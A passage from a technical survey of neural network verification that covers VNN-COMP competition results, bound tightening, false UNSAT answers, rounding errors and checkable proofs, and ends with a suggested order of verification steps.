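VNN-COMP measures whole tools, so its results are a good guide to the state of the field but don't reliably show the value of any single tightening. Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. These were 20 seconds per query for safeNLP, which covers sentence classifiers, and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The teams choose among machines that cost the same to rent, so some tools run on a GPU and others on 64 processor cores.

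Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they answer within the time limit. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100. As a result, the 18 queries about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, count as much in total as the 1,080 in safeNLP.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). α,β-CROWN decided 94 per cent of all the queries, but the fraction varied a good deal between benchmarks.

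| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 100% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 89% | 89% | 55% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80% | 79% | 60% | 69% |
| Kaulen's hard queries | 60 | 63% | 55% | 27% | 33% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% | 32% |

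These percentages leave out the penalties. NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP despite deciding 963 queries, because it also gave 86 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, with 1,567 points out of 1,600, according to Kaulen and colleagues. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Some caution is still in order about the size of its lead. Its team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026, and the teams choose their own tools' settings.

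### What the leading tools tighten

Both competition reports describe the best tools as combining linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes, carries split constraints into its bounds, and adds cutting planes. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which they say cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one group of control problems. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

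Vibecheck also optimises slopes and splits cases on a GPU, and it can use zonotopes and a mixed-integer solver. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. PyRAT uses zonotopes and splits either inputs or neurons. NeuralSAT combines bounds with clause learning, which records why a case failed so the search can avoid similar ones.

None of the 13 descriptions mentions merged networks. Even the description of CORA, whose developers have published a way of merging neurons, lists only zonotopes, splitting, and a method that repeatedly shrinks the set of inputs that might be unsafe. No team relied on merging enough to mention it, but this does not prove that merging would fail in a modern tool.

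### Queries that hide a tightening

A tighter method cannot improve the verdict on a query that the loosest method already settles, and the tightness of the bounds hardly matters on a SAT query once an attack has found a violation. A good tightening will therefore look useless on a benchmark full of either kind of query.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation without splitting, so its results show how much of each benchmark is easy. The table compares its answers with α,β-CROWN's.

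| Benchmark | SAT, SuperSimple | SAT, α,β-CROWN | UNSAT, SuperSimple | UNSAT, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |

On MalBeWare, a set of queries about malware classifiers, splitting and cutting planes together gain only one query. Most CORA queries are SAT, so the tools again perform similarly. On safeNLP, SuperSimple decides 76 per cent of all queries, but it proves only 161 of the 418 UNSAT queries that α,β-CROWN proves.

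The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the queries that plain CROWN could prove, which makes it much better for testing a tightening. SuperSimple proves none of the remaining queries. Not all of the gap between SuperSimple and tighter methods comes from the tightening, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

ReluSplitter, another 2026 benchmark, makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. The safety margin at every input stays the same and only the approximation error grows, so comparing results on the original and rewritten versions would be a clean test of a tightening. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 of the benchmark's queries, while SuperSimple decided 52.

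### False UNSAT answers

Tightening removes possible violations from the abstract query, and a faulty tightening can remove a real one. The verifier then returns UNSAT for an unsafe network. This is worse than a false alarm because it gives the user no input to check and no reason to look further.

Such errors can go unnoticed in a benchmark where nobody finds a violation. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023, when the Marabou team reported proofs for every query in a vision transformer benchmark. No entrant had found a violation that would contradict them. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how the tool used an external solver.

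The benchmark returned in 2026, and this time ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT received no penalty here, although it had ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The designers had removed queries where an attack found a violation, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose unsound tools. The 77 answers that ACT gave and α,β-CROWN did not may be right, but agreement between tools cannot confirm them. Those 77 answers also reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

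Zhou and colleagues address this by planting violations that attacks are unlikely to find. For each chosen image, they pick a random point within the allowed radius and assign it a wrong class. They then train a network with two conflicting aims.

1. At the planted point, the wrong class should score higher than the correct one, but only slightly. A large lead would make the violation easier to find.
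2. Wherever an attack looks, the network should still choose the correct class. Training against one attack can undo the effect of training against earlier ones, so the method keeps reusing perturbations from recent rounds.

After training, the benchmark keeps only the planted violations that a stronger attack can't find. Half of the images have no planted violation, so developers can't assume that every query is SAT. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden violations, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

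The 2026 competition used 60 queries of this type. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN decided 59 queries correctly but made one error, which reduced its score to 440. Vibecheck decided only 53 but scored 530.

The competition's error counts do not show how many proofs were false, because they combine false UNSAT answers with invalid or missing counterexamples. They also exclude answers that an unsound method happens to get right. SobolBox, for example, bases its UNSAT answers on samples, and it gave 115 of them on ACAS Xu without a penalty.

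### Testing a tightening for bugs

Sampling can expose some bugs with little computation. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves the bounds are wrong.

The same idea works for the other tightenings. For a merged network, one can check at each sample that N'(x) ≥ N(x), or that N'(x) − N(x) ≥ d if the tool has raised c by d. In the running example, the difference at x = 20 is 720, which is consistent with CEGARETTE's d of 686. If a bug had produced a d of 740, the check would have failed at this input.

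Passing these checks proves little, since the samples may miss the inputs where the error matters. ACT itself gave ten wrong answers. A developer should also run the tool on queries with known answers. SoundnessBench provides such queries, and so does the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose author built 100 of them from logical formulas, half of which are satisfiable.

### Rounding

A bug-free verifier can still return a false UNSAT, because computers round their results. Suppose N(x) = 34x, the largest allowed input is 21.01, and c is 714.2. The true maximum is 714.34, so the query is SAT. A computer that kept only three digits would round this to 714, which is below c, and answer UNSAT. If it always rounded upper limits up, it would get 715 and leave the query undecided, which is sound.

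Computers keep about seven digits in single precision and sixteen in double, and rounding errors can add up over the millions of operations a large network needs. Proofs that barely succeed are the most vulnerable to these errors, and they are probably common, since a verifier usually stops tightening as soon as its limit drops to c. Rounding can also affect the tightening, for instance by making d slightly too large.

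Many answers in the 2025 competition depended on tiny differences. The organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
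| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Applying the tolerance changed the scoring of 433 UNSAT answers from correct to wrong and left the number of SAT answers unchanged. Many of the 433 may be right for the exact query, but they leave almost no room for rounding. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers with or without the tolerance.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by widening every range enough to cover them. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, but they do not claim the same soundness there.

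### Proofs that another program can check

As a more thorough safeguard, the verifier can write out a proof of each UNSAT answer. A separate, much simpler program can then check the proof, so the user no longer has to trust the verifier's code.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that when a verifier combines linear programming with case splitting, the proof is a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point is a case split, and each end point is a case that the verifier found to contain no violation. For each end point, the proof stores multipliers for the case's linear constraints. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction.

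In the a + b example, the tree has the three cases found earlier. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁. Multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The proof only has to store the multiplier, so the checker does not have to search for it. The checker also confirms that the three cases cover every possibility.

These proofs can be very large because they cover every case in the search. Producing them takes memory, and the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format does not support. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to require proofs of UNSAT answers eventually, but did not in 2026.

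### Proofs for abstract queries

A proof about a merged network says nothing about the original unless the merging was sound. In their 2025 paper on proof production, Elboher and colleagues therefore combine two proofs:

1. If the abstract query is UNSAT, then the original query is UNSAT.
2. The abstract query is UNSAT.

Together, these imply that the original query is UNSAT. The two proofs are independent, so the method can use any merging technique with its own proof rule and any verifier that produces proofs.

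The procedure runs the CEGAR loop with an ordinary verifier and tries to produce the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer. If either attempt fails, it refines the network again. This avoids writing proofs for rounds that end in false alarms, but the last abstract query has to go through a verifier twice.

The paper uses Marabou for the second proof. For the first, it gives rules for CORA's merging method, which deletes neurons and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's biases. The checker goes through the network layer by layer, confirming that the remaining weights match the original's and that each new bias interval equals the deleted neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. Each step can only enlarge the set of possible outputs, so the final set contains the original output.

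An error in the paper's example shows why this check is useful. The deleted neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, and the paper correctly derives this interval. But its translation of the network for Marabou uses [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper had given as the range of the whole output. The two intervals do not overlap, so an UNSAT result for the translated query would prove nothing about the original network. A checker that compared the translated query with the derived interval would catch the error.

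The method has no measured results yet, although Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs. Their rules cover merging based on intervals but not on the zonotopes that CORA normally uses. A checker could remove the verifier's rounding errors from the result by using exact arithmetic, but the proof would then describe the network in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network would still round.

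### A working order

The evidence favours trying cheap steps on the original network before building an abstract one.

1. **Attack the original network.** SuperSimple's simple attack found 85 per cent as many violations as the 2026 winner. If the attack succeeds, no tightening is necessary.
2. **Bound the original network's output.** If the upper limit is at most c, the query is UNSAT. This settles nearly all the safe queries in some benchmarks, such as MalBeWare.
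3. **Optimise the slopes.** This needs only more passes of the same kind.
4. **Split into cases.** The verifier should carry the split constraints into its bounds and add clipping and cutting planes if it supports them. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries that SuperSimple could not.
5. **Tighten the neurons that cause the false alarms.** Joint constraints or exact encodings take much longer to compute, so they make most sense for a few neurons with large weighted gaps. If the network is small, a mixed-integer solver can take over the whole query.
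6. **Try merging last.** It has helped most on UNSAT queries that would take the verifier hours. The published gains come from older verifiers, so the unmerged query should keep running alongside.

A SAT answer needs to be checked with a forward pass on the original network, whichever step produced it. An UNSAT answer should go through the sampling checks and, where possible, a second tool with different code. If a wrong answer could cause serious harm, a verifier that produces proofs is worth using, even if it is slower.

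A simple stopping rule is to give each step twice as much time as the one before. The earlier steps combined then take less time than the current step is allowed, so trying them first adds little time. Moving on early also makes sense if the upper limit has stopped falling. In the example with c = 2, clipping could go on forever without proving the property, but three cases were enough to prove it.

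When the total time runs out, the user should record the query as undecided, along with the best upper limit reached. A longer run is worthwhile mainly if that upper limit is still falling towards c. In Kaulen's 60,000 queries, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent undecided after 1,000 seconds each, but 14 per cent on one network. A sensible total time therefore depends on the network, and a trial on a sample of its queries can show how many more a longer run would decide.
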